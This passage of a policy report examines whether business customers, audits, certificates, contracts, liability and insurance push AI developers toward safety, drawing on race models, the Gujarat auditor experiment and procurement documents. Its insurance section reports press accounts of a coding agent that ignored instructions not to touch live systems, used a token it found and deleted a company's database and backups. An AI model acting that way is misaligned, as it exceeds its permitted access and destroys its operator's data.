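Business customers could make a developer do more safety work by demanding an audit, but this would slow the race only if they also accepted later releases.

One developer's restraint also achieves little. If one developer adopts the research share that the common rule would set, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, but the drop is only 27% of what a rule for all three would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are more hopeful. They told UChicago News that they expect rivals to slow down once a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large compared with what each developer keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. The main scenario is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals do not respond to a small slowdown.

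Publishing research would work better than restraint by one developer. If all three developers published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added. They would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

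### Where customers fit in

Gan leaves customer services out of the developers' payoff. When developers put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into research, none is left for customers, and the developers lose nothing. No real business with large enterprise contracts could act this way. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether customer pressure strengthens or weakens safety governance.

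Including customers in the analysis could change the result in either direction. If current sales were profitable enough, a developer would move computing power from research to serving customers, which would slow the race. But if customers always bought the most capable model, being ahead would be worth more, and the race would speed up.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), does count the services that customers receive. It models one developer and a regulator that wants more safety research, and examines whether the computing power for it should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers cuts their services now, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when that research ends and frees its computing power for customers.

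At first the developer gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would receive during the takeoff period, and the developer does the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. For a sacrifice this small, taking computing power for safety from customers loses less value than taking it from research, as long as customers could use more than 63.5% of all computing power once the research ends. If they could use less, some should come from research too.

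The answer changes when research already takes more than about 64% of computing power, because slowing research then causes little delay. Gan compares this threshold with figures in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Serving paying customers took at most 38% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. At least 73% went elsewhere in that half-year, so Gan concludes that extra safety work should come out of capability research. This conclusion is tentative because the 73% also includes computing power for free users and Anthropic's internal use, and because other reasonable assumptions would reverse the conclusion.

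The prospectus also states that demand for computing power has historically exceeded supply, and that Anthropic is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic sells less than its customers would buy because it values the research above the lost revenue. If that is right, current customers have less influence over the company than their share of its revenue suggests. They may still influence it indirectly, since research is valuable partly because it helps Anthropic stay ahead of rivals for later contracts. Gan's model does not include prices, so it cannot show whether customers would pay for the safety work.

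### Cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when the price of computing power changes. Each developer buys some and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning, and a disaster hurts everyone. Safety is

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*), with *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

- *s* is the odds that the developer causes no disaster.
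- *X*ₛ and *X*ₚ are the computing power it uses for safety and for performance.
- *p* is its performance.
- *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power.
- *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.
- *A* and *B* are constants.

Suppose that *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and that cheaper computing power leads a developer to use twice as much of it for both safety and performance. If *θ* is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by about 29%, because the added performance increases the risk by more than the added safety work reduces it. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds rise by about 19%. For identical developers, a higher price for computing power makes everyone safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

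When improving performance makes safety much harder, a small discount for a single developer can increase the risk of disaster. A large enough discount leaves rivals unable to compete, so the favoured developer can shift its attention from performance to safety, and the risk approaches zero. Jensen and colleagues mention OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft's cloud business as an example of special pricing. Their result helps explain why a dominant developer might be safer than several close rivals, but it doesn't account for the other dangers of a monopoly.

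The exponent *θ* also describes the market. Jensen and colleagues note that it may be low or even negative where buyers consider a system good only if it is safe. Few people would buy a self-driving car that crashed often, even if it otherwise performed well. In a market like that, cutting safety does not help a developer win. Business customers could create similar conditions for accidents that hurt them, but a model can work well for a bank and still help someone else attack strangers.

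### When self-interest slows a race

Competing firms can restrain themselves without a regulator if they fear the same disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each race, pause or choose any speed in between. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

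What the firms do depends on the "effective hazard", a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the point where safety has kept up. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. The two cutoffs are

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

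With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cutoffs for the effective hazard are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. Above 1, endless racing is unstable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not. Between the cutoffs, both racing and restraint are stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. At an effective hazard of 0.9, for example, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it also races and 0.3396 if it slows down. Both firms would earn more if they kept to a safe pace together.

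Firms can sustain restraint more easily when they are patient, safety research is fast, and they can see each other's progress quickly. A firm that can hide its internal models for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so a long enough delay can end cooperation in the middle range. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to accept the audits of unreleased models that Brundage and colleagues propose, provided that their rivals accept them too.

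In this model, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If a disaster harms only outsiders and the firms keep selling, the effective hazard is zero and the firms race. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they took the wider losses into account.

### Reputation, liability and repeat business

In the launch example, the tests cost $500 million and cut the chance of disaster by two percentage points, so they are worth running if a disaster would cost the developer more than $25 billion. Lost future business could reach that amount. Suppose that enterprise contracts bring the developer $2 billion in profit every year and that a disaster would end them all. If the developer discounts future profits at 5% a year, the contracts are worth $40 billion and the tests are worth $800 million to it. At 10%, the contracts are worth only $20 billion and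 the tests $400 million, so a more impatient developer would launch without running the tests.

Reputation has this effect only if people can trace the harm to the developer and customers then leave. If buyers blame the whole industry, a careful developer suffers for its rivals' mistakes, and its own care protects it less. Customers who cannot easily move their software to another model may stay whatever happens. Those who can easily leave after a disaster can also leave during a delay, so easy switching strengthens safety only if they punish harm more than lateness.

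Liability can make a developer pay for harm to strangers even if its customers don't care about that harm. This works only if victims can prove what caused the harm and the developer has enough money to pay. A developer worth $15 billion cannot lose more than that, so the tests are worth at most $300 million to it, and it still launches. Compulsory insurance could cover larger claims, but it would encourage testing only if careful developers paid lower premiums.

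Customers can also reduce the net cost of delay. If they could verify the tests and rewarded the developer for them with contracts worth $300 million in profit, the net cost of waiting would fall to $200 million, and the developer would wait if it bore more than 20% of the harm. Even a bank that doesn't care about harm to strangers may insist on the tests, because its own regulator or clients would object to a supplier that had caused a disaster.

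## Experiments on paid audits and on competitive races

A safety audit can help a developer win customers only if they believe the result. But the developer may choose and pay the auditor, who then has a reason to be lenient, because a harsh report could lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no audit market in which the audited firm did not hire its own auditor. Their two-year field experiment in India measured how much this arrangement distorts reports, and what changes when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

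### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an annual audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory picks the auditor and agrees on a fee with them.

The regulator recertifies auditors every two years, can strike off those who file false reports, and bars an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, because factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000.

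The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules, and the other 240 carried on as before.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in year one; 35,000 to 52,500 in year two, depending on accuracy |
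| Rechecks | None announced; a sample late in year two | A random 20% of readings |

For the rechecks, staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The late rechecks at ordinary factories did not affect anyone's pay and served only to show how accurate ordinary audits were.

The auditors' reports were very inaccurate. For soot and dust, auditors reported 93% of the ordinary factories as within the legal limit, while the rechecks found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 56% of rechecked readings complied with the limits, and auditors falsely reported another 29% as compliant.

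The reform cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more violations at factories under the reformed rules.

If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, a pass was correct about 66% of the time in an ordinary audit and about 92% of the time under the reform. A reader who ignored the audits and assumed that every reading complied would have been right 56% of the time.

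Pollution fell too, although the evidence for this is weaker. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories. For one measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, where the limit is 30. The improvement came mostly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few ordinary factories with extremely high pollution also enlarge the estimate, which shrinks to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest 1% of readings. They argue against capping because those factories had long records of violations.

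Under honest audits, the dirtiest factories made almost all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This was probably because the regulator reserved severe penalties mostly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

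The trial tested all the changes as one package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody rechecks the work, and rechecks achieve little if factories can choose a lenient auditor.

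### How a weak certificate attracts worse sellers

Gujarat's audits were compulsory, but each year about 30% of the factories failed to file one. The value of a voluntary certificate also depends on who applies for it.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices and let them display a seal. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The trustworthiness ratings came from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a fresh email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the programs that sites offered to scan them for spyware. Edelman's summary of the research, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, reports that 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites were untrustworthy, based on a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites.

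To see how this can happen, suppose that a seal costs $500. An honest shop with a good reputation would gain only $400 in extra sales from it, so it doesn't apply. A dishonest shop, which careful visitors would otherwise avoid, would gain $2,000, so it applies. If the certifier checks almost nothing, the seal ends up mainly on dishonest shops. If the certifier instead catches nine out of ten dishonest applicants and keeps their fees, a dishonest shop can expect to gain only $200 for its $500, so it doesn't apply. Once visitors notice, the seal becomes worth more to honest shops, and they start to apply.

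For a seal to be good news about a seller, it must satisfy

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

which means that trustworthy sellers must obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones do. A certifier may have little interest in making this true. Edelman (2006) points out that certifiers earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for turning an applicant away. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that it did carry some positive information.

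Edelman suggests that the certifier could stay in business because visitors were slow to see through a worthless seal. On this account, reputable companies founded the scheme and gave the seal a good name, which worse sites could exploit until visitors learned.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also said that, of four sites Edelman had singled out as certified, two had left the programme and a third had never been certified and was on the list by mistake. Its objection that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy has some merit, because a site can bombard its users with email and still follow its published privacy policy. Edelman accepts that the two standards differ but argues that ordinary users take a seal as a sign of good business practice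 in general.

Edelman also had an interest in the dispute, since he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The study compares existing sites without random assignment, so something other than lax checks may explain part of the gap. For example, certified sites might be more commercial and collect more data. However, the gap persisted when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

### An experimental race

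Audits and certificates affect whether customers can recognise a careful developer. The race hypothesis is that competition makes developers careless. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tried to observe this directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them up and asked each to play a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 players.

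In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

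Unsafe choices also created a risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The rules imply these average earnings in a race of nine rounds, the expected length:

| Maximum risk | Both players always safe | One unsafe choice against an always-safe rival | Both players always unsafe |
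|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 109 | 61 each |
| 60% | 59 each | 103 | 27 each |
| 90% | 59 each | 99 | 7 each |

A player who makes a single unsafe choice beats a rival who makes none, and that choice adds little risk even when the maximum risk is 90%. At the two higher risk levels, both players do far better if both stay safe, but each is tempted to be the first to make an unsafe choice.

Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered predictions that players would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would affect how they played. The results supported neither prediction. The gap between 64% and 56% is also hard to interpret, because the researchers added the 10% group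 later and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After adjusting for background and attitude to risk, they found that the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The rival's last move did predict a player's choice. In a simple version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4, which would turn a 45% chance into 66%. Safe moves also tended to follow safe moves. This fits only loosely with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda's expectation that rivals will slow down if one firm credibly commits to caution, because both players' choices depend on everything that has already happened between them.

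The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The pattern reversed after a player's own unsafe choice. The game's rules alone may also have produced the effect, because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback. A player who was behind therefore risked nothing by choosing unsafe development until they caught up, whereas a real developer in second place can still release a model that does damage.

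The researchers found these patterns in analyses they chose after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment needs to confirm them. A more basic limitation is that the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe, because every player had a rival and the same prize to win. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people took more risks when their chances were poor or when the winner took most of the prize, although the effect varied with the details. The race also had no customers to reward a careful player and no victims, so an unsafe player endangered only their own winnings.

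### Applying the results to AI developers

The Gujarat trial applies best to product assurance. A second auditor can check whether a developer really deletes customers' data on schedule, much as the engineering colleges rechecked the first auditors' readings. For frontier safety, a second team could rerun a test on the same model and catch a false score. But pollution readings can be compared with a legal limit, while tests for dangerous capabilities are still open to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that there is no agreed numerical measure of either AI systems' capabilities or society's capacity to control them. An auditor that wants to please a developer may therefore only need to choose an easy test and report the score honestly.

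Gujarat's factories also had reason to fear a regulator. In a market without one, customers would have to punish a bad audit themselves, and a customer such as a bank has little reason to do so when the audit concerns harm to strangers. Even an honest report on such a danger might change nothing unless a regulator, a court or an insurer acted on it.

Auditors may also depend more on each client in AI than they did in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms served hundreds of factories, because there are only a handful of leading developers and losing one would seriously hurt an auditor's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have more reputation to protect, but add that in the United States this has not kept reports reliable without oversight. The same concern applies to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside a developer, if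 the developer selects and pays them.

Large customers could copy the Gujarat scheme by paying into a common fund that picks the auditor and pays for rechecks. The Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of roughly $7,300, by a tentative estimate. Those benefits came from lower pollution, so they went largely to people outside the factories. A fund for frontier AI safety would likewise mostly protect people other than the customers, so customers would have little reason to pay into it.

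None of these three studies measured how much business customers would pay for a safer AI model. The closest evidence is a study cited by Edelman, which found that sellers on comparison-shopping sites could charge more without losing customers if they had a seal. Those buyers were paying for the seal, whether or not the seller deserved it. An experiment on AI could ask purchasing managers to choose between contracts that differ in price and in whether the extra safeguards protect the customer or the public.

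## What customer security reviews, certificates and contracts require

Purchasing managers state much of what they want in the questions they send suppliers and the contracts they sign. A supplier that answers badly can lose the sale, so these documents are better evidence of demand than an opinion survey. One hypothetical buyer is a European bank that wants an AI model to summarise loan files and draft letters to borrowers.

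### What the bank asks

The bank first decides how closely to examine the supplier. It can use the method in the *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) from FS-ISAC, an association through which financial firms share information about cyber threats. Staff from Goldman Sachs, Mastercard and other firms helped write the guide. The bank scores its planned use from 1 to 3 in five areas: the use case, integration with the business, confidential data, resilience if the service fails, and potential for exposure. The highest score determines how many questions the supplier gets. Loan files are confidential and the letters go to borrowers, so this bank scores its use a 3 and sends the longest list.

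The shortest list suits research and education and covers basics such as privacy notices and which underlying model the supplier uses. The middle list adds legal compliance, model validation and the supplier's content moderation. The longest adds data retention, change management, logs and proof of audits.

All five scores describe the bank's own use. If an employee tries out a developer's most capable model on public documents, the developer gets the shortest list, however much damage a hacker could do with that model.

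Schwenger (2024), in *Revamping Third Party Vendor Assessments for the Age of Large Language Models*, published a complete sample questionnaire. Schwenger belongs to the AI working group of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security standards. The sample has 66 items, which can be sorted by who would suffer from a bad answer:

| Subject | Items | Who would suffer |
|---|---|---|
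| Supplier's name, products, support and prices | 8 | Nobody directly |
| Security, privacy, legal exposure, bias, accuracy and reliability | 48 | Mainly the customer |
| Harmful output and misuse | 10 | The customer and perhaps outsiders |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities, decisions to delay a release, halts to training | 0 | Mainly outsiders |

That makes 48 items on product assurance, none specifically on frontier safety and 10 where the two overlap. A few items could move between the second and third rows, but none belongs in the fourth. One of the overlapping items concerns red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A developer could answer it by describing tests of whether the model helps to make bioweapons, or attempts to make a chatbot insult customers. The bank could not tell from the item's wording which of these it needed to hear about.

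Schwenger offers the sample as a "strawman" for others to adapt, and newer questionnaires are more detailed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) covers governance, security, privacy and operational resilience. The framework behind it has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). American universities share a questionnaire called HECVAT, which covers cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and compliance, according to EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*. SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT?* counts 321 questions in it. The University of Massachusetts (UMass) requires it from every supplier with an AI product.

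If the groups that maintain shared questionnaires added one question about tests for dangerous capabilities, hundreds of customers would be asking about frontier safety with almost no extra effort. The answers would matter only if some of those customers were prepared to reject a supplier over them.

### What the certificates cover

A supplier can answer many of these questions by attaching an auditor's report. The two most common standards for AI are SOC 2, a reporting standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

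| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over customers' data and the service | How an organisation manages the risks of its AI |
| Examiner | An accounting firm | A certification body |
| Who pays | The supplier | The supplier |
| What the auditor sees | Policies, system settings, logs, samples of records | Policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, staff interviews |
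| Result | A detailed report, usually confidential | A certificate for three years, with yearly checks |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Not required | Not required |
| Halt to training | Not required | Not required |

A SOC 2 audit always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. For example, an auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check whether the supplier closed their accounts on time. Closing those accounts also helps to stop someone from stealing the AI model, provided the supplier included the relevant servers in the audit.

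ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to covering frontier safety, because it requires an organisation to consider how its AI could affect individuals and society. But the organisation decides which risks to accept. A developer could record that its next model might help attackers, accept that risk through its normal procedure, and go on training and keep its certificate. If the developer had made its frontier safety policy part of the audited system, an auditor could at least check whether it had followed that policy.

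Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer business customers SOC 2 reports, and Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Suppliers choose and pay the auditors, so the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues measured in Gujarat could arise here. RockCyber, a consultancy, warns on its blog that teams who review an AI supplier with the usual SOC 2 checklist miss what makes AI different.

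The best example of audits driven by customers is still Synthesia, the video company. Voica recalls that its lawyers and security staff used to answer each customer's questions by hand over months of negotiation. After the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sped up sales, Synthesia went through an audit for ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for information security, and began considering a third standard, on privacy. If his account is right, each audit sped up sales enough to cover its cost, which encouraged the company to pursue the next.

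Synthesia, however, sells an application, and its account of misuse gives less support to the hypothesis that safety pays. In 2022 state actors used a handful of its videos to spread disinformation. The company then banned news-like and political videos, but still allowed enterprise customers to make them. It also let the US standards agency NIST test its safeguards by attacking them. Voica presents these steps as a response to the misuse and doesn't mention any customer who asked for them.

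### Terms that the law puts in the contract

A European bank can't simply accept a supplier's standard contract. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), or DORA, keeps financial firms fully responsible for their legal duties when a supplier does the work, and lists what the contract must contain. The Dutch markets regulator AFM explains that some terms must appear in every agreement, and others only where the service supports a critical or important function.

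Every contract must deal with nine matters:

- the services and any subcontracting
- where the supplier works and keeps data
- data protection
- return of the data if the supplier fails or the contract ends
- service levels
- help after an incident
- cooperation with the authorities
- termination
- the supplier's part in the bank's security training

For critical functions there are six more:

- precise performance targets
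- warning of anything that could disrupt the service
- contingency plans and security measures
- cooperation in simulated attacks
- rights to monitor and audit the supplier
- an exit plan

All fifteen concern the service that the bank buys.

As written, the audit right is the strongest of these terms. DORA calls for "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" by the bank or someone it appoints. A person who wrote to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, called this wording "very troublesome" and saw a conflict with the law on communication services. But the right is meant to let the bank monitor how the supplier performs for it. It does not clearly extend to a model that the developer uses only internally, or to a decision about whether to launch one. If an inspection would affect other clients, the two sides can also agree on other forms of assurance, which can leave the bank relying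 on reports such as SOC 2 again.

Some suppliers' contracts state that the six extra terms are unnecessary. In the *DORA Addendum* for CodeRabbit's AI code review tool, the parties acknowledge that the tool only supports software development and so does not directly support any critical function. But the bank stays responsible for complying with DORA whatever the contract says. If the tool reviews its payment system's code, the bank must judge for itself whether the tool supports a critical function and, if it does, obtain the audit right.

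Banking regulators sometimes look at the dangers of frontier AI. Tauschek and Lang report in *Anthropic's "The Briefing"* that regulators in three countries held briefings in spring 2026 about an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release broadly. None of DORA's fifteen contract terms addresses such dangers.

### What developers promise about their models

The bank has now checked a particular model and would like to keep using it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined whether providers promise this, using 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and terms of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the hosting company Together AI, all accessed on 29 October 2026. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes, and every contract reserved the provider's right to change or end the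 service.

Four of the providers compare as follows:

| Provider | Stated notice before retiring a standard model | Actual notice | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for a version of GPT-4.1 | May update services; customers can leave if functions shrink materially |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for a version of Mistral Large | "Reasonable" notice, with no number of days |
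| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash | May end any programming interface at any time without liability |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement in the sample | Termination on 30 days' notice |

OpenAI and Mistral thus gave half the notice they had stated. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in this case.

The study has two weaknesses. One person coded all the passages with help from a language model, and the study covers only public documents, which do not show what large customers negotiate in private. For example, Together AI's terms allow an individual order form to include a guarantee.

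Without a guarantee, the bank's checks can go out of date. Facchini also had AI models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, one model still available under the same name favoured graduates of elite universities only about four fifths as much, and its overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. A bank that tested such a model for bias before signing could be relying on outdated results.

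But a guarantee could also hinder frontier safety, because a developer may need to withdraw or restrict a dangerous model quickly. Facchini records that Anthropic's Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If its contracts had promised six months' notice of any change, Anthropic would have had to break them to do this. Customers who want stability would therefore need to allow an exception for urgent safety measures, as OpenAI's notice policy does.

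Developers make firmer promises about data than about their models. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) is part of its commercial terms, and Anthropic may amend it only as far as changes in data protection law require. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice before retiring a model appears only in documentation, which the company can edit at any time. This difference is partly due to EU data protection law, which requires any supplier that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits and report data breaches without undue delay. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore owe both duties to a European bank whose personal data they process, even if the bank doesn't ask for them. Neither duty applies when a model helps someone attack a third party.

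A developer can edit its published frontier safety policy, so the bank can enforce the policy only if the contract refers to it. Facchini reports no such clause, but was not looking for one. Redress Compliance's *The Clauses That Actually Define Your Anthropic Deal*, which advises buyers on what to negotiate, doesn't include one either. Its seven clauses cover falling prices, model retirement, data handling, intellectual property, spending commitments, service levels and renewal. Redress Compliance's *Why Standard Enterprise Software DPAs Are Insufficient for AI* advises regulated buyers to seek a right to audit the contracts between OpenAI and the other companies that handle customers' data.

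Contracts can also protect outsiders by restricting the customer. An archived, outdated version of Anthropic's commercial terms required customers to follow its usage policy, make reasonable efforts to ensure that their own users did so, and cooperate with reasonable requests for information. Here the developer checks the customer, and it could lose a sale by insisting on these terms.

### Who pays for an accident

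Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, using versions available on 12 February 2026. OpenAI indemnified its enterprise customers, meaning it promised to cover their losses, against some third-party claims over the model's output. The indemnity excluded test versions of OpenAI's products and cases where the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features".

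The exclusion gives customers a financial reason to leave safety features on. If a publisher turned off a filter it found annoying and an author then sued over copied text, the publisher would have to pay for its own defence. This incentive is useful for the harms that the indemnity covers, but it gives the publisher no extra reason to keep a filter whose only purpose is to prevent harms that nobody would sue it for.

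Contracts also limit what the developer owes, and suppliers of business software commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the bank pays $2 million a year and a leak of loan files costs it $20 million, such a cap leaves the bank with at least $18 million of the loss. This helps explain why customers check so much before they sign. In the travel agency model, caps leave safety investment unchanged as long as customers can observe the safety work. A cap does not bind people who never signed the contract, but they still have to prove what caused the harm.

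Consumers sign different terms from businesses, so consumer terms are a poor guide to what a bank can get. Treude reports that Anthropic's consumer terms limit its liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the consumer terms of six AI services, in 21 documents copied on 6 November 2025. All six providers refused to give any assurance about quality and could change the service without notice. The enterprise contracts in Facchini's sample are hardly better at protecting customers from changes without notice.

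### When insurers could put a price on safety

An insurer that covers a developer's liabilities has to estimate how likely a claim is, so it could charge careful developers less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists other ways an insurer can reduce risk, such as inspecting the developer, making safety standards a condition of cover, making the developer bear part of every loss, and refusing to pay after gross negligence. But insurance also gives the developer less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

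In the launch example, tests that cost the developer $500 million cut the chance of a $50 billion harm from 3% to 1%. An insurer that covered the whole $50 billion would expect to save $1 billion if the developer ran the tests. It could offer a discount of $600 million, and both would gain. But if the policy covered only $500 million, the insurer would expect to save $10 million, and no discount it could afford would persuade the developer to run them. An insurer that can't tell whether the developer ran the tests has no basis for a discount.

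Insurers may also do the job badly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. It finds that insurance can add most where a catastrophe harms outsiders, and least where accidents harm a firm's own customers, because the market already punishes those accidents.

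Insurers typically exclude such catastrophes, and according to the paper, the market probably won't fill this gap without government help. The paper's preferred solution is to require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally one they own together, which would have the expertise and the motive to monitor them all. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned.

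Insurers have also started to exclude more ordinary AI losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover.

In *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a firm can pass a loss from its AI on to an insurer only if it can show that it had enforced limits on what the system could do, establish what the system did, and show that a policy covers the result. They describe press reports about a coding agent, said to run on Claude, that deleted a company's live database and its backups. The agent had instructions not to touch live systems, but it found a password-like token that gave it access.

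An insurer that applied these criteria would reward the customer for restricting access and keeping records. The developer would feel some pressure too, since customers would want a model that produces good logs. But Leung and colleagues leave out attacks in which only the attacker uses AI. The Chinese hackers' use of Claude against networks in Vietnam was such an attack, so a Claude customer's insurance would not have affected it.

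### Documents that developers must provide anyway

A developer that answers the bank's questions may be doing so to comply with the law as much as to satisfy a customer. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose AI models to document each model's capabilities, limits, architecture and training data for companies that build on it. Several of Schwenger's items cover the same information.

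Other laws put duties on the customers, who then ask their suppliers for evidence. Facchini cites New York City, where employers have needed an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools since July 2023. The AI Act also requires risk management, logging and technical documentation for high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. If the bank starts using the model to score loan applicants, it will need records for the regulator that only the developer can supply.

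For the most capable models, the AI Act's requirements go beyond anything in Schwenger's questionnaire. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce risks to society at large, and report serious incidents. They report to the EU's AI Office, but the act does not require them to show the results to a bank.

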